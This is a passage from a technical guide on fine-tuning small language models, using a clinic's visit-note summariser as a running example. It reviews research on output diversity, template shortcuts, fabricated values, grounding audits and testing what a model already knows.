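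*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives evidence on whether training on small datasets reaches the minimum loss. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question, so people who fit the description could answer differently. The researchers compared the chance that two of the model's answers match with the chance that two people's answers match. The difference can't exceed the square root of KL(f ‖ q), so it must approach zero as the loss approaches its minimum.

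Before tuning, three of the models were too repetitive. Their answers typically matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Results with smaller sets were less predictable. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to the human level, first moved away from it, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey. With 1,000 examples, the clinic's model might therefore produce the most common value even more often than it appears in the training data.

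Matching the training distribution is the goal of a simulated survey, but for the clinic it means inventing follow-up dates in realistic proportions. The same few dates would recur, much like the invented figures in financial summaries described in the next section.

### When the grammar of a prompt decides the answer

A template can also lead a model to answer a question wrongly when the model is able to answer it correctly. Shaib and colleagues showed this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* with facts from TRex, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. Each fact is a pair, such as Paris and France, that belongs to a relation, such as country, occupation or genre. They treated each relation as a domain and gave it a single syntactic template, or sequence of parts of speech.

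The researchers kept the wording neutral, so no prompt named its relation. For example, a country prompt reads "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and its target is "France". The researchers fine-tuned the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models, for three epochs on 21,606 examples from 17 relations.

They then tested five variants of each prompt. The examples below belong to the country template.

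| Variant | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" |
| Synonym | Similar words, same grammar | "Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" |
| Antonym | Opposite words, same grammar | "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" |
| Disfluent | Random words, same grammar | "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" |
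| Paraphrase | Same meaning, new grammar | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and" |

Each variant appeared in both the template for the pair's own domain and another domain's template. For example, Paris might appear in the template that was used only for genres in training. The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions of the models, with the pair's own template before the slash and another domain's template after it.

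| Variant | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Changing the template cut the largest model's accuracy on exact prompts from 0.94 to 0.40. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones, and accuracy fell by a similar 0.45 to 0.57 in versions without instruction tuning. The wrong answers often fit the new template. For Catalonia, the model answered "Spain" under the country template but "province" under a template from the relation "instance of", which links a thing to its type.

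The models also answered antonym prompts as accurately as synonym prompts, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that syntax can override meaning. The antonym example in the table supports this only weakly, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is nearly a double negative and is close to the original meaning. Other antonym prompts reverse the meaning more clearly, such as one in which "common ignorance" suggests that two things "rarely" connect.

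The results on the disfluent prompts show that the models did not go by grammar alone. These prompts keep the same sequence of parts of speech, yet accuracy with the pair's own template was only 0.13 to 0.24. Zewe's news article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* reports that models often gave the correct answer to complete nonsense, but they did so for at most about a quarter of the disfluent prompts.

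Part of the effect may come from small words rather than grammar. The antonym example and the original prompt share "is", "to", "a" and "with", while the disfluent example shares only "to" with the prompt. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The difference hardly matters for a team with templated data, since its templates repeat both the grammar and the small words.

The neutral wording of the prompts is a more serious limit on what the study shows. No prompt named its relation, so the template was the clearest clue to it, and using that clue was a sensible way to lower the loss. "Province" is arguably the answer the model was trained to give under the "instance of" template. Real prompts usually specify the information required, as the clinic's template C does, so the effect would probably be smaller with them.

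### Memorisation, and the test of existing models

The 0.54 drop in accuracy when the template changed suggests that memorising pairs such as Paris and France does not fully explain the results. A model that had only memorised the pairs would answer "France" under any template. Memorised pairs or knowledge from pre-training may still explain the 40% of answers that stayed correct. A model could also store each pair together with its template, which would fit both the high scores and the drop.

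Shaib and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in existing models. They used FlanV2, a public instruction collection built from a fixed set of templates, and put each input into every template for its task. For each input, they counted the templates that led to a correct answer as in-domain and the rest as cross-domain. They then tested reworded versions of both groups. The scores on synonym prompts for Sentiment140, a set of tweets to label as positive, negative or neutral, were as follows.

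| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The method itself produces some of this drop. If a model answers correctly or incorrectly under one wording, it will probably do the same under a close synonym of that wording. Any model sensitive to phrasing would show a gap, even if it had not linked a template to a domain.

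Another difficulty is that only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on FlanV2, so the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. By their criteria, a model that relies on syntax should also score well on in-domain antonym and disfluent prompts. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.46 and 0.15 on these, which looks more like reliance on particular words. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on both variants of E-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which fits the syntactic pattern better. Llama 4 Maverick's synonym score on that test was almost the same in both groups (0.84 and 0.81), which the researchers read as memorisation.

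One altered Sentiment140 prompt asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet. GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude was positive, which answers the usual question instead of the one in the prompt.

The controlled experiment is still good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to associate a template with a kind of answer when the two always occur together. The clinic can check for this by counting how often each template occurs with each department. If all 20 examples of template D came from cardiology, the model might learn to include a heart condition whenever a user asks for a handover summary. Spreading the templates evenly across departments removes the link. Shaib and colleagues tested no remedy, but according to Zewe they plan to study training on a wider variety of syntactic templates.

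### How chat templates narrow the output

Most chat models use another kind of template, the chat template, whose special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. Software normally adds it to every prompt automatically. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with and without the chat template, across nine open-ended tasks, and measured how varied the answers were.

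Answers were less varied with the chat template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories from the ROCStory dataset, for example, the average distance between the embeddings of its answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety. Raising the temperature also increased variety less when the template was present.

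Yun and colleagues suggest that repeated structure during tuning becomes a strong cue for a narrow set of responses. To test this, they tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same data with and without chat formatting. On the Natural Questions dataset, diversity was 0.50 for the model that used chat formatting throughout and 0.72 for the one that never used it. The model without formatting was more diverse on most tasks, but not on book recommendations. Adding unformatted text to a third of the training data brought little improvement.

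Removing the chat template from a model tuned with it makes the output more varied, but also removes a cue for the behaviour that tuning taught. Without the template, the accuracy of a Llama 3.2 3B model tuned with chat formatting fell from 39% to 24% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but rose from 3.5% to 8.9% on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions.

### Why narrow output is not the same as fabrication

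*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of miscalibration, and those results fit the distinction. Fabrication belongs to the first kind, in which the model's confidence doesn't match whether its claims are correct. Lost diversity belongs to the second, in which the model's answers cover too little of the range of valid responses. Both can occur in the same model.

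*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats variety as the main failure when a question has one right answer, because any other answer is an error. Losing variety on such questions can therefore be an improvement. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through further training and measured how much of the lost diversity came from removing wrong answers and how much from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test but less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. On GSM8K, a math test, one version of the model kept only 36% of the base model's diversity after supervised fine-tuning, but its accuracy was 92%, compared with 56% for the base model.

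Narrowing does harm when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than a single greedy answer. According to Karouzos and colleagues, this happens because the models converge on the misconception.

Lost diversity can also cause fabrication when the correct value is rare. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes this loss partly to the neglect of infrequent patterns in the tuning data. For example, if a clinic's note names a rarely prescribed drug and the model's summary substitutes a common one, the summary is false.

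The clinic therefore can't detect fabrication by generating ten summaries of one note and counting the different answers. If all ten give the follow-up as "two weeks", they are correct if the note includes that date and fabricated if it includes none. Ten different dates would also be fabricated if the note had no follow-up.

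## Checking that each answer can be derived from its input

The training loss is the same for an invented date as for a real one, so the clinic has to compare each target answer with its note before it tunes the model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* similarly warns that if a training answer compliments a user on traits the conversation never mentioned, the model may learn to invent such details.

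The problem is older than today's language models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2017 on neural data-to-text systems, which turned records into fluent text that didn't match them, and a 2020 study of summarisation models that often added content unfaithful to the document.

### Auditing the targets slot by slot

The clinic first splits each target into claims, which are statements that could be wrong on their own. "Ibuprofen 400 mg as needed" contains three claims, one each for the drug, the dose and the schedule. A reader who sees only the note then marks each claim as grounded or ungrounded. A slot's ungrounded share is the fraction of its claims that are ungrounded.

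Readers need a common rule for borderline cases. A sensible rule is that a claim is grounded if a qualified person could derive it from the note using general medical knowledge, without knowing anything else about the patient. "Upper respiratory infection" passes when the note says "URI". "Two weeks" passes when the visit was on 3 March and the note lists an appointment for 17 March. A dose doesn't pass merely because it is the usual dose for that drug.

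Suppose the clinic's audit gives these results.

| Slot | Claims | Ungrounded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 1,300 | 13 | 1% |
| Diagnosis | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Medication | 2,400 | 72 | 3% |
| Follow-up | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Total | 5,700 | 305 | 5.4% |

The overall share of 5.4% looks tolerable, but more than half of the ungrounded claims are in one slot. All 1,000 targets give a follow-up date, and 180 of the notes contain none. (The derivation in the previous section assumed 250 such notes.)

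The 18% figure understates the problem, because all 180 notes without a date have targets that give one. For each slot, the clinic should therefore also report how often the target states the fact when the note lacks it, which for dates is 100% of the time.

A small sample can show whether a full audit is worthwhile. If the clinic reads 100 random targets and finds ungrounded dates in 18, the 95% confidence interval for the rate in the whole set is about 12% to 27%. That rate is high enough to justify reading the rest, which the clinic must do to find the other targets that need repair.

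Software can make a first pass by searching each note for the numbers and dates in its target. It will flag some grounded claims, such as when the note has "a fortnight" and the target has "two weeks". It will also pass some ungrounded ones, such as when the note gives "two weeks" as the duration of a cough but the target uses it for something else. Passing an ungrounded claim does more harm because nobody looks at it again, so a person should read the flagged claims and a sample of those that passed.

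### Deleting the claim, adding the input or writing "not stated"

Deleting is the quickest repair, but its effect depends on what the clinic deletes. If it discards all 180 examples, every remaining note contains a follow-up date, so the model gets no training on notes without one. If it deletes only the follow-up line from those targets, the model can learn to omit it. A colleague reading the summary then can't tell whether the note lacked a date or the model missed it, and software that expects four fields may fail. Deleting a claim works better in free prose, where readers don't expect a particular sentence.

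Adding the missing input makes sense when the claim is true and its source exists. For example, the clinicians who wrote 200 of the targets may have looked up some dates in the appointment system. The clinic could add the appointment record to those prompts, but only if the finished system will also receive it. Otherwise, the repaired examples train the model for a situation that never occurs in use. This repair isn't possible where the labelling model made up the date, because there is no source to add.

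For most of the 180 targets, the best repair is to replace the date with "not stated". This preserves the format and gives the model an answer to use when the fact is missing. Correcting only a few targets isn't enough. If "two weeks" fills 60% of the targets, as in the earlier derivation, the clinic must correct about 68 targets before "not stated" becomes the most common value.

Too many such targets can make the model output "not stated" even when the note contains a date. OpenAI warns that if 60% of the training answers are refusals but only 5% of answers in use should be, the model will probably refuse too often. After the repair, 18% of the clinic's follow-up slots would contain "not stated". That is reasonable if about 18% of the notes in daily use lack a date, which the clinic can check in its logs. The clinic should also count how often the tuned model outputs "not stated" for held-out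 notes that do contain a date.

### Invented amounts in financial summaries

The study of financial summaries mentioned at the start shows how much a model can fabricate when its inputs lack the facts that the output format usually contains. Li and Liu tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on about 1,000 synthetic examples of summarising financial texts and extracting their key points and risk factors. They trained for one epoch (about 63 updates) with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen model to 4 bits per weight.

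The model then summarised 240 new inputs with greedy decoding: 160 synthetic ones and 80 excerpts from 10-K filings, the annual reports that companies file with the US securities regulator. Half of each group contained absolute figures, such as an amount of revenue, and the rest contained only percentages or no figures at all. A detector flagged outputs with invented currency amounts.

| Inputs | Number | Base model | Tuned on 1,000 examples | Tuned with added question-answering and calculation data |
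|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no absolute figures | 80 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real filings, no absolute figures | 40 | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with figures | 80 | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Real filings, with figures | 40 | 35% | 90% | 85% |

Other results made the tuning look successful. On an automatic five-point scale, the score for extracting key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9 and the score for risk factors from 3.6 to 4.4, but the summarisation score fell from 4.7 to 1.6. A team that had tested only extraction would have seen no sign of a problem. Each score is based on only ten samples.

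The tuned model's fabrications were repetitive. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its summaries, "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% and "USD 1033 million" in 28%. None of these appeared in the base model's summaries.

One excerpt from a filing reported that data-centre revenue had risen 142% and gave no amounts. The base model's summary kept the 142%. The tuned model's summary replaced it with 13% and added revenue of USD 1.3 billion, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income, none of which was in the excerpt.

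Li and Liu call this template injection and say the model inserts memorised values. They don't report how often those values occur in the training targets, so memorisation is a hypothesis. The recurring amounts use very few distinct digits (1033, 1038, 1011, 1.3, 3.3). A model that writes numbers one digit at a time could produce them under greedy decoding by choosing the likeliest digit at each step, even if no target contained that amount. Searching the training targets for "3.3 billion" would help distinguish the two explanations.

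The paper also reports no grounding audit, so readers can't tell whether the amounts in its training summaries came from the inputs. If many summaries contained amounts that their inputs lacked, the model was trained to invent them, and the team should repair those summaries. If all the amounts were grounded, the training set may have had no examples of a good summary without amounts, and the team should add inputs without figures. Li and Liu suggest adding examples of appropriate abstention but did not test this.

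### Which of the financial results are reliable

As a control for the amount of data, the study included a model tuned on 3,500 examples of the same kind. Its overall fabrication rate was 64.6%, compared with 82.5% for the model tuned on 1,000. This drop is poor evidence that more data of the same kind helps, because the larger set caused a new fault. In all 27 synthetic cases that Li and Liu describe, the model repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit. Most of the repeated content was grounded, and the repetition left little room to invent anything else.

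The last column of the table gives the results when the training data also included 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. The overall rate rose to 90.8%, and Li and Liu conclude that training in numeracy amplifies fabrication. However, the rate rose only for inputs with figures, from 69.2% to 91.7%, and fell from 96.7% to 90.0% for inputs without them. We also can't attribute the change to numeracy alone, because the finance questions and calculation exercises were added together.

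Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives 98% for the numeracy model, while the tables give 90.8%. The paper reports an overall rate of 5.4% for the base model, but its counts add up to 15 of 240, or 6.3%. These discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison between the base and tuned models.

The detector's errors matter more because they may inflate the tuned model's 90% for real filings with figures. The detector flagged 14 of the base model's 40 summaries of the same filings, but Li and Liu inspected those 14 and found that the model had copied the figures faithfully. Checked against human labels, the detector missed only 1 of 88 outputs with invented amounts but wrongly flagged 7 of 54 without them. Six of those seven were the base model's summaries of filings with figures.

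Li and Liu's evidence linking template phrases to fabrication is partly circular. They report invented amounts in 84% of the tuned model's outputs that contained a template phrase and in none of the four that didn't. But the phrase "operating cash flow of USD" begins a currency amount, and the detector looks for currency amounts. The phrase can also precede a correct figure. For synthetic inputs with figures, all 80 outputs contained a template phrase, but the detector flagged only 47.

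The results for inputs without absolute figures avoid most of these difficulties, because any currency amount in a summary of such an input is ungrounded. The tuned model invented amounts for 116 of these 120 inputs, and the base model did so for 1. The two human annotators agreed on every output they checked in this group. The recurrence of particular amounts is also well supported. The base model copied amounts from its inputs but never produced "USD 3.3 billion", so that amount probably did not come from the inputs.

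Both findings come from one older 7-billion-parameter model, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. They show that a short fine-tuning run on a small synthetic dataset can remove a model's restraint almost entirely, but they don't show how often this happens with newer models or other datasets.

### How grounded targets can weaken reliance on the input

A dataset can pass the audit and still teach a model to ignore its input. If the note and the target both contain "two weeks", the target is grounded, but a model that always writes "two weeks" will get the example right without using the note.

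Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, studied how tuning affects whether a model answers from its input or from what it learned in pre-training. Their tests put the two in conflict, for example by supplying a passage in which the capital of France is Lyon and then asking for the capital. They tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on general instruction datasets and repeated the tests throughout training.

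The models' reliance on the input rose at first and then fell, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. When Llama 2 7B was trained on the TULU dataset, the share of its answers that followed fictional passages rose from 40% to almost 90% and then declined. The peak often came well before the end of the first epoch.

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall on questions about capitals. It still occurred when they removed training examples about countries and capitals, so the model wasn't simply memorising the relevant facts. It also occurred when they kept only the examples with an input passage. It even occurred with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose targets would all pass a grounding audit, because the passage contains each answer word for word.

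The fall almost disappeared when they removed the 25% of examples whose targets the model could predict most easily without the input. They therefore attribute the fall to examples in which the input only repeats what the model would have generated without it.

The effect comes late because of the loss function. If the model gives a target token probability *p*, the loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

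| Stage | Example that needs the input | Example with a redundant input |
|---|---|---|
| Early | *p* = 0.10, push 0.90 | *p* = 0.60, push 0.40 |
| Late | *p* = 0.95, push 0.05 | *p* = 0.80, push 0.20 |

Early in training, the examples that need the input have more influence, and the model improves on them by attending to the input. Once it has mostly learned them, the redundant examples have four times as much influence, and the model can improve on those by relying on its prior. Goyal and colleagues proved that this pattern occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the passage also rose and then fell, but they don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

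The earlier tokens in a target can also make the input unnecessary for predicting later ones. During training, the model predicts each token from the input and the correct earlier tokens. Once a summary of a clinic note says "amoxicillin", the usual dose is a good guess even without the note. A model trained on many such summaries might write the usual dose even when the note specifies a different one.

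Tuned models don't always end up worse than they began, although the word "inversion" may suggest that they do. In one of the paper's main results, reliance rose from 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35% as training continued, still slightly above where it started.

### Newer tests of the same effect

In a more recent study, *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did find models that relied on their input less after tuning than before. They asked Qwen3-4B questions about scientific papers, then edited the fact that determined the answer, keeping the rest of the paper consistent, and asked again. In another version they deleted the evidence, so the right response was to abstain.

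The comparison covers the base model and three tuned versions: one tuned on answers alone, one on a larger model's written reasoning, and one by on-policy distillation, in which a larger model corrects the small model's own attempts. The "old answer kept" column covers the questions that a model answered correctly before the edit.

| Training | Correct on original paper | Correct on edited paper | Old answer kept | Abstained when evidence was missing |
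|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| Answers alone | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Written reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| Distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

Every method improved accuracy on the original papers and made the model less responsive to changed or missing evidence. A team that tests only on ordinary inputs would see only the improvement in accuracy. Tuning on answers alone, the method closest to the clinic's plan, had small effects. The confidence interval that Xu and colleagues report for the gap between original and edited papers is for distillation, which had the largest effect.

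Distillation also did more harm where the base model more strongly preferred the original answer. It raised the rate of kept answers by about 5 percentage points where that preference was weak and by about 20 points where it was strongest. For the clinic, this suggests that errors will concentrate where an unusual value replaces a very common one.

Chat formatting may contribute to the effect. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, tested whether models could find one sentence hidden in a long text. Most instruction-tuned models did worse than their pre-trained versions, but largely recovered without the chat template. Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, retrieved 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The tuned models could still find the sentence, but they paid less attention to text marked as the user's.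 Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from training examples they could answer without the input.

Other studies limit how far these findings generalise. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three released models. When a single sentence asserted something false, the tuned versions followed it in 22% to 37% of cases and the base versions in 65% to 87%. When a longer passage elaborated the same false claim, the tuned versions followed it in 88% to 99% of cases, almost as often as the base versions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied source about 94% to 100% of the time, however certain they were of their own answer.

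A full visit note resembles the longer passage, so the clinic's model will probably follow most of what is clearly written in it. Clipped entries such as "f/u 5 wk" are closer to the single sentence and are worth checking separately. Missing facts are probably the greater danger, because the note then contains nothing to counter the model's prior.

Tuning can also make a model rely more on its input. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* found that models trained on examples with supporting text grounded their answers better and depended less on stored knowledge. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models tuned with more context made better use of supporting text, but generally did worse when the text was missing or wrong. That drawback matters for a model that answers questions from memory, but the clinic could accept it because a summariser shouldn't answer from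 memory. These results fit those of Goyal and colleagues if the effect of tuning depends on whether the model needs the input to predict the target, and not just on whether the input is present.

### Editing notes so that the answer depends on them

The clinic can adapt the earlier shuffled-note test to find redundant notes before fine-tuning. It gives the base model a few sample summaries to show the format, then compares the loss on each slot value with and without the note.

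When Goyal and colleagues removed the most predictable quarter of the examples, benchmark scores fell. Doing the same to the clinic's data would mostly remove routine visits, which make up much of its real work. Editing some of the notes instead keeps those visits and trains the model to base its answers on the notes.

| Sentence in the note | Target for the follow-up slot |
|---|---|
| "Review in two weeks." | two weeks |
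| "Review in five weeks." | five weeks |
| (sentence deleted) | not stated |

A model that always writes "two weeks" gets only the first version right. Xu and colleagues tested a related method. They added paired documents that support different answers to the same question, and a training objective that favours the answer each document supports. Across two datasets and two model sizes, this recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy lost to distillation on edited papers and kept 80% to 85% of the gain on original papers. On the dataset in the table above, abstention rose from 14.4% to 19.1%, still below the base model's 22.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on edited notes lacks the extra objective and may achieve less.

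Training on changed facts can also reduce accuracy. Goyal and colleagues enlarged the Alpaca dataset by 10% with examples containing substituted names. The model then followed altered biographies more often, but it did no better on instructions to change the ending of a famous quotation, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. They attribute the drop to the added examples discouraging answers that agree with known facts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless uses such examples to make models rely more on retrieved documents than on what they learned in training.

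The clinic can reduce this risk by editing facts such as the follow-up date, which can change without contradicting anything the model has learned about the world. Changing a diagnosis or dose might produce a note that makes no medical sense.

It should also limit the number of deletions. Adding a version without the date for each of the 820 notes that have one would raise the share of "not stated" to 55%, which is the imbalance that OpenAI warns about. Adding 100 notes with deleted dates and 100 with changed dates would bring it to 23%. All versions of a note must be kept together in either the training data or the held-out data, or the test will include notes nearly identical to those the model was trained on. Edited versions of the held-out notes can later be used to test for fabrication.

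## Checking the answers against what the model already knows

A grounding audit compares each target with its note, but some targets also depend on facts that no note contains, such as what "URI" stands for. If the model learned the fact in pre-training, the example only gives it practice using it. Otherwise, the example teaches a new fact, and several studies have found that learning new facts during fine-tuning can damage a model's recall of old ones.

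The clinic therefore needs to find out which of its targets contain facts that are new to its base model. This matters even more when a model answers from memory, as a support assistant tuned on product documentation does, because almost every target then teaches or reinforces a fact.

### How SliCK sorts facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a procedure for testing what a model already knows. It counts a fact as known if the model can produce the correct answer when prompted. Because the answer can change with the examples in the prompt and the randomness of sampling, SliCK prompts the model many times.

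1. Write the fact as a short question with one correct answer.
2. Put four solved questions of the same kind in front of it. This is a 4-shot prompt, and it shows the model what form the answer should take.
3. Make ten such prompts, each with a different random choice of solved questions.
4. For each prompt, take one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5. This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers.
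5. Compare every answer with the correct one and assign a category.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
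| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The first three categories together count as known. The Unknown category seems to contain few facts the models already knew, since after fine-tuning, the models in the study answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The researchers also inspected 100 answers that didn't exactly match the reference, and 90 of them were wrong. The other 10 were paraphrases or gave a different level of detail.

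A fact can also be classed as Unknown because the question is ambiguous or the label is wrong. Several American towns are named Benedict, so even a well-informed model might not answer "Hubbard County". If a silver label is wrong, the model will rarely produce it, and the check will flag the fact as Unknown. Someone qualified should read the flagged facts before the team discards or relabels them.

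The categories apply only to the model that produced the answers. If the clinic switches to another base model, it has to run the check again.

### Running the check on a small dataset

Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to sort their full dataset. Sorting a thousand facts the same way would take 170,000 answers. That is manageable if the answers are short and the model is small, but the clinic can use far fewer.

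Testing can start with distinct facts instead of examples. Suppose the 1,000 targets rely on 120 facts that the notes don't state, mostly expansions of abbreviations and generic names of branded drugs. The full procedure for these 120 facts then takes 20,400 answers.

The clinic can also generate fewer answers and still get the same categories. The greedy answers alone separate HighlyKnown from MaybeKnown facts, so the clinic needs to sample only when all ten greedy answers are wrong, and it can stop at the first correct sample. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 47% of the facts would have needed only the ten greedy answers, which would bring the average per fact down from 170 answers to 95 or fewer.

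A rougher version skips the sampling and treats WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts as one group. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) merged these groups in *Gradual Learning* because separating them took a lot of computation. With this version, the clinic would need only 1,200 answers, but it would flag more facts that the model partly knows. For example, if a model has an independent 2% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, all ten attempts will fail 82% of the time, but all 170 will fail only 3% of the time.

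Using fewer prompts is a worse way to reduce computation. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten, the tuned model answered more of the supposedly Unknown questions correctly, so the category contained more facts the model already knew.

Even with ten prompts, the category of a single fact is uncertain. Li and colleagues sorted the same facts twice with Qwen2-7B, and about 10% changed category. MaybeKnown was the least stable category, with 22% of its facts moving. No fact moved between HighlyKnown and the lowest group, which merged WeaklyKnown and Unknown. Because of that merging, the retest doesn't show how stable the boundary between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is, although that boundary decides which facts a strict filter removes.

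The clinic should make sure that no solved question in the prompt has the same answer as the question under test, because that would reveal the answer. When comparing answers, it should also accept every correct form, such as "upper respiratory tract infection" for URI.

SliCK works only for short answers. For a longer target, the clinic can split the text into claims, as in the grounding audit, and write a question for each claim that depends on outside knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test their method on long texts.

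### What unknown examples did to PaLM 2-S

Gekhman and colleagues then tested what happens when a model trains on unknown facts. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions generated from Wikidata facts. Each training set had 6,142 examples from 12 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a musician's record label, but the sets differed in their share of Unknown examples.

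The researchers trained all of the model's weights for 50 epochs, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked between the fifth and tenth epochs, and stopping training at that peak is called early stopping. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training set, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

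Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, and longer training usually made the drop larger. The drop could have come from the Unknown examples themselves or from the loss of the useful examples they replaced, so the researchers removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the filtered sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained on the filtered sets lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, so longer training alone didn't cause the drop.

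The models learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. At the early-stopping point, they had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones, so most of the harm had not yet happened.

A linear equation summarises the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (K/N) − 8.3 · (U/N)

K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer, and N is the size of the training set. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For a set that is half Unknown, it predicts 36.4% accuracy once the model has learned every example, and 39.8% if training stops when the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. The model trained on this mixture scored 38.8% after 50 epochs and 43.0% with early stopping, so the equation underestimates both scores but gets the drop between them roughly right.

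Training only on Unknown examples had the largest effect. The model scored 37.5% at early stopping and 25.8% after 50 epochs. The last column of the table shows the change in each category multiplied by that category's share of the test set.

| Test questions | Share of test set | Early stopping | 50 epochs | Effect on total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 23.5% | 95.6% | 55.8% | −9.4 |
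| MaybeKnown | 25.8% | 52.9% | 36.6% | −4.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 17.7% | 6.5% | 12.2% | +1.0 |
| Unknown | 33.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | +0.9 |
| All | 100% | 37.5% | 25.8% | −11.7 |

Most of the loss came from facts that the model had answered most reliably before tuning. It had given the right answer to every HighlyKnown question under all ten prompts, but after 50 epochs it missed 44% of them.

The harm also reached seven relations that were absent from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Scores on these relations dropped by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the trained relations.

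These training sets were heavily templated, with 6,142 examples sharing 12 question wordings, one for each relation, such as "Where is [E] located?" Every training set used the same 12, so the experiment can't show whether the templates contributed to the harm. It was also limited to one model, short answers and full fine-tuning.

### Why partly known facts made the best training examples

A cautious team might keep only the facts its model knows best. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on one category at a time, with 6,142 examples each time.

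| Training examples | Early stopping | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
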